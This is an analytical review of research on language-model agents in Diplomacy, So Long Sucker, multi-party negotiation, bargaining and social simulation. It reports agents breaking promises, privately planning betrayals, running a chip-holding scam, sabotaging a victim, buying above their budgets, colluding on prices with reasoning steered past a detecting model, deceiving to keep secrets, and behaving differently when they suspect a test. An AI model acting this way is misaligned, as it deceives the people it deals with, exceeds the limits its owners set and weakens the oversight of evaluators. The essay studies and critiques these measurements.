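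### Broken promises in Diplomacy

Meta's Cicero played Diplomacy at a human level in 2022, but it needed training on human games and a separate planning system. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) introduces software that lets ordinary language models play. The software describes the board in text and gives each agent a private diary. After negotiating, an agent summarises what it agreed, writes whether it intends to keep its word, and rates every other power on a five-point scale from enemy to ally. It then writes its reasoning, followed by its orders.

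The researchers measured reliability in four models, each of which played France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o found the promises in France's messages, and another judged whether France's next orders kept them. The average share of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2.

A failure to act counted as a broken promise, so an agent that meant to help but gave the wrong order scored the same as one that attacked its ally. Duffy and colleagues published separate rates for four kinds of promise. Promises of defence (mostly non-aggression pacts) and neutrality mainly require an agent to hold back. Promises to join an attack or support another unit require it to act. Combining the four rates, weighted by how often each model made each kind of promise, gives this comparison:

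| Model playing France | Broken promises to hold back | Broken promises to act | Promises to act, as a share of all promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 62% | 44% |
| Mistral Small | 26% | 76% | 40% |
| Qwen3 | 27% | 67% | 43% |
| Kimi K2 | 36% | 63% | 56% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understand the strategic cost of promises and break the ones that would most limit their freedom. Passive play would produce the same pattern. An agent that never moved its units would keep all its promises to hold back and break all its promises to act, without intending to deceive. Many of the models left their units in place more than half the time. Mistral Small did so in 58.9% of its orders before the researchers rewrote the prompt to encourage attacks.

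Supporting an ally was also harder than attacking one. The printed prompt listed an agent's own legal moves and the ways its units could support one another, but the agent had to work out how to support another power's unit. Across the models tested, the game rejected 6% to 14% of orders as invalid. Invalid orders are too rare to explain a 62% failure rate by themselves, but legal orders that did nothing useful could account for much of the rest.

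Broken promises to hold back are better evidence of betrayal than broken promises to act, because an agent usually has to do something to break them. Kimi K2 broke promises to hold back almost three times as often as Gemini, although the two were nearly equal on promises to act. If each promise were independent, Gemini would keep five promises to hold back in a row about 51% of the time and Kimi about 11%. Real promises are not independent, since an agent that has just attacked a neighbour will probably attack it again.

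All these rates depend on the judge, GPT-4o. It counted phrases such as "Let's..." as implicit agreements, and it also counted conditional promises, which an agent may have had good reason to drop if the other side didn't do its part. When the researchers gave it 50 messages at three temperature settings, its judgements matched 84% of the time. Chance alone would have produced about 68%, based on the reported agreement score (a kappa of 0.5). Because this check compared GPT-4o only with itself, it can't reveal mistakes that the model makes every time.

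Duffy and colleagues leave out of their results better evidence than they include: the judge's labels for broken promises and the agents' statements of intent. The judge had to label each broken promise as opportunistic, strategic, chaotic or made under pressure, and the agents had already written whether they meant to keep their agreements. These statements could show which failures were planned, as in the repeated games of Shi and colleagues, where most broken announcements were premeditated.

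### When an alliance ends

Checking only the next set of orders can miss the delayed betrayals for which Diplomacy is famous. In one game, Kimi K2 played France and threatened Italy with war unless it withdrew two armies. In return, France offered to move an army to Tuscany and discuss a demilitarised zone. Italy complied. Three seasons later, Kimi wrote in its diary that the army in Tuscany could move to Rome and disrupt Italy's southern holdings, and it invaded Italy. The orders immediately after the original message would probably have shown France keeping its promise.

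Kimi behaved very differently as Turkey against a Russia played by OpenAI's o3. It could have defended Constantinople but gave it up for a ceasefire, and Russia then took the rest of its territory. As Russia was eliminating it, Kimi accepted defeat politely and passed on intelligence about Italy. Duffy and colleagues think Kimi dominates weaker models and submits to stronger ones. But Kimi also played a different country and had a different position on the board in each game, and two games are too few to separate these explanations.

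Loyalty may also keep an agent from winning. With negotiation, o3 scored only 0.65 points more than Kimi in the main benchmark, a gap that chance could easily explain. Without negotiation, the gap was 3.1 points. The score adds up years survived, centres held and a bonus for winning early. Other powers rated o3 unusually well for its size, and the researchers suggest that good relations made it reluctant to take friendly powers' territory. Negotiation may instead have helped Kimi, or the gap may have changed by chance.

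The agents often disagreed about whether they were allies. GPT-4o rated more than 40% of its relationships lower than the other side did, for instance treating a power as an enemy when that power considered itself neutral. Kimi K2, Grok 4 and DeepSeek matched the other side's rating 60% to 70% of the time. Almost all the models rated the other powers as increasingly hostile as they gained territory, while the other powers' opinions of them stayed closer to neutral. A growing power could therefore drop an alliance while its partner still considered it an ally. Kimi K2 broke the most promises, even though its ratings often matched the other side's.

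### How people and models negotiate

In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used Qwen3-8B to label players' messages from about 4,000 human games for eight tactics: discussing moves, sharing information, giving reasons, building rapport, apologising, complimenting, reassuring and expressing personal thoughts.

Players who used any of these tactics tended to gain more supply centres that year. Discussing moves had the strongest correlation with gains, at 0.24, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation. Players who wrote more also used more of every tactic. Winners used more tactics than losers with the same number of centres, although a player with a promising plan may have more to discuss.

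The researchers then had three small models write one reply in each of 1,000 situations from the human games. A version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning differed most from people in its tactics. Li and colleagues suggest that training focused on mathematics and programming may leave a model less able to negotiate like a person. The ordinary version of Llama 8B was closer to people, which supports this suggestion. But Magistral, which is also a reasoning model, was the closest of all, so reasoning training can't be the whole explanation. Magistral is three times as large as the two Llama models.

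All three models offered less reassurance and shared fewer personal thoughts than people did. Training them on 18,420 messages from human players who went on to gain territory brought their overall style closer to people's, though they still had difficulty with these two tactics. The models wrote single replies and never played a full game, so the experiment can't show whether a more human style would have helped them keep an ally or win more territory.

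### So Long Sucker

John Nash and three other game theorists designed So Long Sucker in 1950 so that every alliance would have to end. Four players take turns placing coloured chips on piles, and a player whose chip matches the one beneath it captures the pile. A player who runs out of chips must leave the game unless they can persuade another player to donate one, and the last player left wins.

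*We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* describes an informal project that ran 162 games in January 2026. In 146 of them, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B played one another. In the other 16, four copies of Gemini played one another. Agents could write private thoughts with an optional tool, and in some games they could also send messages.

The article's main finding is that the winners changed as games grew longer. GPT-OSS won 67% of games with three chips per player and 10% with seven, while Gemini rose from 9% to 90%. The results table in Apart Research's *Deception Scales* shows that this compares short games without messages to long games with them. These are the figures for each type of game:

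| Game | Gemini 3 Flash won | GPT-OSS 120B won |
|---|---|---|
| 3 chips, no messages | 9.3% | 67.4% |
| 3 chips, messages | 34.9% | 32.6% |
| 7 chips, no messages | 70% | 20% |
| 7 chips, messages | 90% | 10% |

The reversal occurs only in the games without messages. With messages, Gemini was already slightly ahead in short games, and its lead grew in long ones. Gemini won most of the long games even when it couldn't send messages, which weakens the article's explanation that manipulation builds up over a long game. The percentages are consistent with 43 games in each three-chip row and only ten in each seven-chip row. If so, the 20-point advantage from messages in long games is two wins, which is well within chance. The effect of messages in short games is better supported, because Gemini's wins rose from about 4 to 15 out of 43.

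The project also counted 107 contradictions between an agent's private and public text. In one, Gemini privately planned to join Blue, eliminate Yellow and then betray Blue, but told Yellow that they could both win by working together. This is good evidence of an intention to mislead, because Gemini wrote the plan where the other agents couldn't see it.

The total number of contradictions is less convincing than the example. Apart Research attributes nine of them to GPT-OSS, which never used the private tool, so those nine can't be contradictions between private thoughts and public messages. Neither write-up explains how the project identified the cases. The article also argues that because GPT-OSS left no private thoughts, it was "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speaking without regard for the truth. But GPT-OSS is a reasoning model, so it may have reasoned outside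 the optional tool.

Gemini's best-known tactic was an "alliance bank". It offered to hold an ally's chips, promised to return them later, and then announced that the bank had closed. When it played copies of itself, it never mentioned a bank, and the copies took turns under a "rotation" that they mentioned 377 times. The article concludes that Gemini cooperates with equals and exploits the weak. Four copies of a model may also agree easily because they tend to propose the same plan.

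The count of 237 "gaslighting phrases" is weaker evidence of betrayal. It combines uses of four expressions: "Look at the board" (89), "Obviously" (67), "As promised" (45) and "You're hallucinating" (36). An honest player could use any of them, and might well write "As promised" after keeping its word.

A follow-up with the same main title, *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, covers 605 games in which one person faced three models. The people won 88.4% of the games. Kimi K2 wrote 21,040 private thoughts and won 3.5% of its games against people, while GPT-OSS wrote two and won 2.1%. Writing more private thoughts brought little success, although the models also differed in other ways and played in different teams.

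### Deals that need several parties

In a negotiation among several parties, an agent may need a group to agree only once, at the end. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023) studied such a negotiation in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, where six agents discussed a building project with five open issues and 720 possible deals. Each agent had secret scores for the options and a minimum total it would accept. After 24 turns of discussion, the agent proposing the project named a final deal. The deal succeeded if it met the minimums of at least five parties, including the proposer and the party providing the budget.

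The experiment tested which reasoning steps helped, though it is now mainly of historical interest because it used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. An agent could use a private scratchpad to calculate its scores for earlier deals, infer what the others wanted, generate three candidate deals, select one and plan its next turn. *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (García, Hájková and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with GPT-4o mini. The table gives the share of games that ended in a successful deal.

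| Reasoning steps in the prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 30% |
| All five | 15% | 70% |
| All except candidates | 45% | 70% |
| All except candidates and planning | 28% | 70% |
| All except candidates and earlier scores | 81% | 80% |
| Only selection and planning | 60% | 70% |

For GPT-4, the content of the reasoning mattered more than the amount. GPT-4 did no better with all five steps than with none. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that when it generated several candidate deals, it favoured those with high scores for itself, which the other agents were less likely to accept. Asking it to infer the other agents' preferences raised success from 60% to 81%.

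GPT-4o mini did better with every set of reasoning steps than with none, but the choice of steps hardly mattered. García and colleagues say their results confirm the benefit of leaving out candidates and earlier scores. But each version played only ten games, so the difference between 70% and 80% is a single game. The five versions with reasoning succeeded in 36 of 50 games, compared with 3 of 10 without it, which is fairly good evidence that some reasoning helped.

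It may not have helped the agents negotiate, however. When GPT-4o mini played the proposer alone, it found a successful deal in nine of ten games after one round of reasoning and in eight of ten after six. The full group of six agents also succeeded in eight. The public description of the project revealed much of what each party wanted, since an environmental group, for example, would obviously oppose permanent damage. The other agents didn't vote, and a program accepted the deal on their behalf if it met their minimum.

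Abdelnabi and colleagues also tried to create an alliance against one party. They told one agent to sabotage the talks by pushing for deals that another agent, the victim, would oppose and others might like, so that the victim was isolated. GPT-4's success rate fell from 81% to 58% when the researchers named the victim and to 63% when the saboteur chose one. The named victim also got a lower score in the final deal. The attack worked best when the saboteur wanted much the same things as the two parties with a veto, so shared interests may have held this group together more than anything the agents said to one another.

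Some of the smaller models in the replication misplaced the markers around their scratchpad, so the program showed their private reasoning to everyone. This happened in 45.8% of responses from Qwen 2.5 7B and in none from GPT-4o mini. An alliance formed after such a leak is weak evidence of whether an agent can win trust while hiding its intentions.

### Trading without promises

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared people with models in a simpler game. The researchers, several of them from Google DeepMind, had three players trade coloured chips over nine turns. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player had a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour. A player offered chips of one colour in exchange for chips of another, and either of the other two players could accept.

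The 216 human players competed in groups of three. Groups of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Bayesian agents then played the same games. A Bayesian agent is a program that assigns a probability to each set of values the other players might have. It proposes the trade with the highest expected gain and updates the probabilities after each response.

Suppose the agent values red chips at $0.80 each and wants four of them. If it offers four green chips in return, it gains $1.20, and a player accepts if red is worth less than $0.50 to them. With no other information, there is a 69% chance that at least one of the two other players accepts, so the expected gain is $0.83. If it offers only three green chips, it gains $1.70 with a 52% chance of acceptance. The expected gain is then $0.88, so the agent offers three. If both players refuse, it learns that red is worth at least $0.375 to each of them.

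The table shows how much of the greatest possible total gain each type of group achieved.

| Players | 2 colours | 3 colours | 4 colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| GPT-4o, more deliberation | 68% | 64% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, more deliberation | 45% | 43% | 33% |
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% |

The versions with more deliberation generated several proposals and reasoned about which to choose. The ordinary versions also had chain-of-thought prompts, so the comparison is between more reasoning and less. Qian and colleagues report that the extra reasoning had no significant effect on the total gain, but their appendix shows that it made Gemini significantly worse with four colours.

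GPT-4o matched people's total gains but traded differently. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, and many later said they had tried to be fair. The models often offered more chips than they requested, sometimes five for one, and the other agents usually accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered, and many of their proposals were refused. Each type played only with its own kind, so the totals show how well each group traded, but not which type would have gained the most in a mixed group.

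Each trade took effect at once and the players couldn't talk, so they couldn't make promises and later break them. Two players who kept trading with each other might look like allies, but each could have been taking the best offer available every time.

### What counts as a betrayal?

These experiments use such different evidence that their results can't go on a single scale of loyalty.

| Experiment | Evidence of an alliance | Evidence of a betrayal |
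|---|---|---|
| Duffy and colleagues | Agents' ratings of one another | The next orders don't fulfil a promise |
| Apart Research | Proposals in messages | Private text contradicts public text |
| Abdelnabi and colleagues | A deal meets enough parties' minimum scores | Not measured, though a saboteur can lower its victim's score |
| Qian and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured |

Suppose Italy promises to support France and means it, but then gives an invalid order. This counts as a broken promise in the Diplomacy experiment, but Italy did nothing wrong by the private-text standard in So Long Sucker. Both judgments would be reversed if Italy had planned to betray France but never got the chance.

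Counting broken promises can also make a treacherous ally look better than a clumsy one. In Diplomacy, if Italy keeps nine promises to France and then breaks the tenth by seizing Paris, it has broken only 10% of its promises. France would much rather have a neighbour that never attacks but breaks 50% of its promises by bungling support orders. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to record what each agent intended before it gave its orders, whether it gave a legal order that could have kept the promise, and how much the failure harmed its ally.

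## How far do results from simulated games apply to agents acting for people?

Simulated negotiations correctly suggested that a stronger model would get its owner better terms, but simulated games are a much weaker guide to how people would behave in the agents' place. To predict how its purchasing agent will act, a company can put the same model in the simulation, whereas a researcher studying people has to show that a language model acts as people do. In both cases, the game may have been in the model's training data, or the model may treat it as a test.

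### Agents that traded real belongings

For a week in December 2025, Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 Anthropic employees (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). Claude first interviewed each person for under ten minutes about what they would trade, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend and negotiated in ordinary messages without consulting the employee it represented.

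Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each participant's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the owners then exchanged the goods.

The table gives Anthropic's estimates. The p-value is the chance of an effect at least this large if there were really none.

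| Comparison | Effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Opus instead of Haiku: deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Opus instead of Haiku: price when selling | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Opus instead of Haiku: price when buying | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Told to bargain hard: chance that an item sells | +5.2 points | 0.43 |
| Told to bargain hard: price when selling | +$0.95 | 0.275 |
| Told to bargain hard: price when buying | +$0.56 | 0.778 |

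The median price was $12, so a difference of $2.50 was substantial. Sellers who wanted hard bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. The figures in the table account for this difference in asking prices.

The evidence on instructions is weaker than the evidence on models. Anthropic assigned Haiku at random, whereas participants chose their own instructions. The p-value for buyers also implies a margin of error of about $4 either way, larger than the difference between Opus and Haiku. Anthropic could therefore have missed an effect of instructions to bargain hard that was as large as the effect of the model. Anthropic notes that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) did find that people's prompts affected their agents' results.

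The agents could follow instructions about style. When one participant asked for "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck", the agent wrote every message in that persona. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* compares the failure of hard-bargaining instructions with its finding that poker agents played no better when given a rule. The parallel is loose, because the poker rule prescribed particular actions and "negotiate hard" does not.

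People who had the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. Participants rated the fairness of Opus and Haiku deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was fair to both sides. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. The difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had preferred Opus. Participants took part in five or six trades per market, so the worse prices probably cost a typical Haiku user only about $15 in total.

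These results are consistent with the simulated negotiations but don't show that better reasoning was the cause. Opus and Haiku differ in many ways, and Anthropic did not compare either model with and without reasoning. PieArena's comparison with business students also measures only the deals, not what produced them.

### Agents that broke their budgets

An agent's owner also needs to know whether it will respect a spending limit. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025, a different group from PieArena's) tested this in simulation. Nine models haggled over 50 real products, including cars, electronics and homes. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, with five budgets per product. For a phone that retails at $1,000 and costs the seller $700, the budgets would be $1,200, $1,000, $850, $700 and $560. At $560, the seller would lose money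 at any price within the buyer's budget. The prompt told buyers to reject any deal above their budget.

| Model | Bought above budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 (reasoning model) | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini (reasoning model) | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
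| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

The study's text gives GPT-3.5 a rate above 10% for buying over budget, which contradicts its table. The three reasoning models were the least likely to sell at a loss, but as buyers they went over budget more often than DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o mini. R1 did so about three times as often as V3, its closest counterpart without built-in reasoning. Another model, GPT-4o, extracted the prices and decided whether the two sides had agreed, so some of the rarer violations could be its mistakes.

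The averages also don't show that models overspent only when their budgets were below the retail price. If the overall rate gives each budget equal weight, Qwen2.5 7B overspent in about 20% of negotiations at the three lower budgets, and o3 in about 4.6%. These are the negotiations in which the limit matters and the agent often ought to walk away. PieArena's high compliance rates came from models that had already passed a test of whether they would walk away.

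*The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), a summary from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes an agent that paid $900 for an iPhone that retailed at $1,000, although the buyer had only $500. Jiaxin Pei, one of the researchers, advises people to use shopping agents to find information but not yet to make decisions.

A payment system could block that purchase without relying on the agent's reasoning, but it couldn't stop an agent from overpaying within its budget. At the highest budget, several of the older models sometimes paid more than the retail price, often after telling the seller how much they had. On average, agents also won smaller discounts when they had more money to spend, with a difference of nearly 9 percentage points between budget levels. All nine models are now old, so these rates are useful for choosing which failures to test for, but not for predicting how often a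 current agent would commit them.

### Resembling people and reproducing them

Simulations of people need a different kind of check. *Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations* (Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues, 2026), a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that researchers are building simulations faster than they validate them. It warns that governments and others may rely on unvalidated simulations for important decisions, and calls for shared benchmarks, open data and repeatable tests. According to *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, the position paper's standard is operational validity, which requires a simulation to reproduce the phenomenon it is about, not merely resemble it.

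In the public goods game, people typically start by contributing about half of what they have, then contribute less each round. Agents that start at half and discuss fairness resemble these people, but they reproduce the human pattern only if their contributions also fall over time and respond to new rules as people's do.

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) compared people's contributions in a repeated game with those of 12 small models that anyone can download. Of the 11 models with enough data, eight matched people's contributions in the first round and none did in the tenth. Seven ended higher than they began, three did not change, and one declined. Contributions from a simple program that responds to what others have given fell from 48% to 7%, much as people's do. The option of paying to punish others, which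 raises contributions among people, lowered them in four of nine models. An economist who used these agents to predict the effect of allowing punishment could get its direction wrong.

Small changes in presentation can also alter the result. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, 2026) reports that rewording the instructions or reformatting the agents' personas moved cooperation by up to 76 points in one frontier model, while the same change moved it by 1 point in another. But an agent that ignores the game is also perfectly stable, so a framework summarised on the *Maximilian Puelma Touzel* page of Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, requires "selective robustness". This means that an agent should ignore changes of wording and respond in the right direction to changes that matter.

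Another approach, used in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026), is to have models predict how an individual user would reply to a post, then compare the predictions with the user's actual replies. This is a harder test than asking raters whether a reply looks human.

### What the written reasoning adds

Reading transcripts can reveal an explanation that isn't apparent from the results. In another of Bin Tareaf's games, 24 agents met in pairs and tried to pick the same name from a list of ten. With five models, the agents agreed from the start and always chose the first name on the list. Bin Tareaf first concluded that the models were recalling a known experiment instead of negotiating. The transcripts suggested another possibility, that agents agreed easily because they all saw the names in the same order. A new experiment tested this by shuffling the list separately for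 each agent. These models still reached agreement, but needed 75 to 129 interactions instead of about 50.

Reasoning can also show where a decision went wrong. The revised version of *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* reports a larger diagnostic run, in which broken rules account for 33.4% of Haiku's interpretable poker errors, down from 65% in the run described earlier, and only 8.4% of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek more often misjudged its chance of winning. Two agents can therefore make similar mistakes for different reasons, and telling them to follow the rule strictly might help only one of them.

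Plausible reasoning can't show that an agent reached its choice as a person would. *Mind or Message?* (2026) tested this in 160 simulated negotiations where the researchers knew what each side wanted. Agents could negotiate fluently while failing to work out the other side's hidden preferences. A reader with only the transcript couldn't distinguish these agents from ones that had understood their partners.

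Reasoning can also hide the behaviour a researcher is looking for. Another position paper on Mila's page describes DeepSeek-R1 agents that set prices for competing firms and tended to keep them high together, even when told not to collude. The researchers could also steer the agents' reasoning towards extreme collusion or strong competition without another language model detecting the difference in the text. They conclude that regulators should certify such agents by their behaviour in representative situations. For a simulation of people, the equivalent is to compare the agents' actions with human data and treat their reasoning as a source of hypotheses.

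### Games the models already know

Most of the games in this literature appear in textbooks, so a model may recall the usual answer instead of working it out. Researchers can test this by changing the payoffs so that the usual answer is wrong.

Bin Tareaf altered the ultimatum game, played for 100 points, to distinguish agents that copy people from agents that follow the payoffs. Normally a player who refuses an offer gets nothing, yet people often refuse offers below about a third of the total. In the altered version, a player who refused got 40 points, so refusing earned more than accepting any offer below 40. An agent that copied people would therefore accept offers between 30 and 40, while one that followed the payoffs would refuse them.

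Refusing an offer earned 40 points, and only a small version of DeepSeek-R1, the one model trained to reason, put its threshold in the right place. It usually refused offers up to 37 and accepted those of 40 or more. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, earning 7 and 3 points less than if it had refused. Its threshold fits the human pattern better than it fits the payoffs. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including one of 10 points.

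The same Qwen3-32B also behaved oddly in a ten-round dilemma where Bin Tareaf had made cooperation the better choice in every round. It always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in the last round of 32% of games. Defecting then makes sense in the standard game, but not in this one.

These results suggest that training in reasoning helps a model respond to the game it is given, but they come from one reasoning model with an incomplete set of runs. Memory is also not the only possible explanation for the other models' mistakes, since whether a model could name a game when asked did not predict how it played.

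The names of a game's actions can affect models' choices more than the payoffs do. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on increasingly disguised versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The larger models cooperated at or near 100% of the time as long as the actions were called Cooperate and Defect, even after the researchers rescaled the payoffs. When the actions were renamed Circle and Square, all four models switched to an erratic mixture of the two. The models may have stopped recognising the game, or they may have been following the friendly associations of the word "cooperate" before the change.

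Disguise made much less difference in tic-tac-toe. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) turned it into a game in which players take turns claiming the numbers 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is equivalent to tic-tac-toe because the numbers fit a three-by-three grid in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. Tic-tac-toe often came up in the models' reasoning when the disguise was mild, and much less often when it was harder to see through. Their play stayed largely the same, which suggests that they were working out moves and not just recalling them.

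The two experiments may have produced different results because they involve different kinds of decision. A model can find a good move in tic-tac-toe by checking what each move leads to, whatever the game is called. In a dilemma with no stated goal, it also has to choose a goal, and a familiar name or story can determine that choice. If so, familiarity is a bigger problem for experiments that measure how cooperative agents are than for those that measure how well they calculate. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem in training by generating new payoffs at every step, so the model can't memorise the answers.

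### Agents that suspect a test

An agent that thinks it is in a test may behave better than it would for a real owner. More realistic settings reduce this suspicion. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared GPT-5.2 in real use, in simulated use and in traditional handwritten tests. On three measures of test recognition, the rates in simulated use were within 2.6 times those in real use. In the handwritten tests, the rates were substantially higher, and the model's suspicions also appeared to affect its decisions more often.

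Making a simulation more realistic can't remove every clue that it is a test. In its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute separates suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment from suspicion caused by the task itself. More realistic messages and tools can address the first. The second may be unavoidable, because a model has good reason to doubt that anyone would put it in charge of a high-stakes decision. The models playing leaders in Payne's simulated nuclear crisis would have this reason for doubt however convincing the simulation was.

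Evidence on whether suspicion changes behaviour is mixed. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models controlling simulated robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes where it voiced suspicion in its reasoning and 39% of those where it did not. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, because more obvious hazards could have both raised suspicion and discouraged unsafe actions. In one episode, a model reasoned that the right answer in a test might be to refuse, but it poured the liquid after deciding that this was probably the expected response.

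In *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026), agents did an ordinary office task, assigning work on behalf of employees, two of whom privately refused to work with the same colleague. Many agents gave misleading reasons to protect that secret, although nobody had told them to deceive. Agents also often wrote that they might be in a test, so they may behave differently when acting for real employees.

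Counting how often models voice suspicion misses any suspicion they don't write down. In the robot experiment, the GPT models returned too little reasoning to judge, and the summaries of Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning contained no sign of suspicion, which is weak evidence that it had none. Researchers can avoid relying on the text by giving a model the same decision in more and less realistic settings and comparing what it does.
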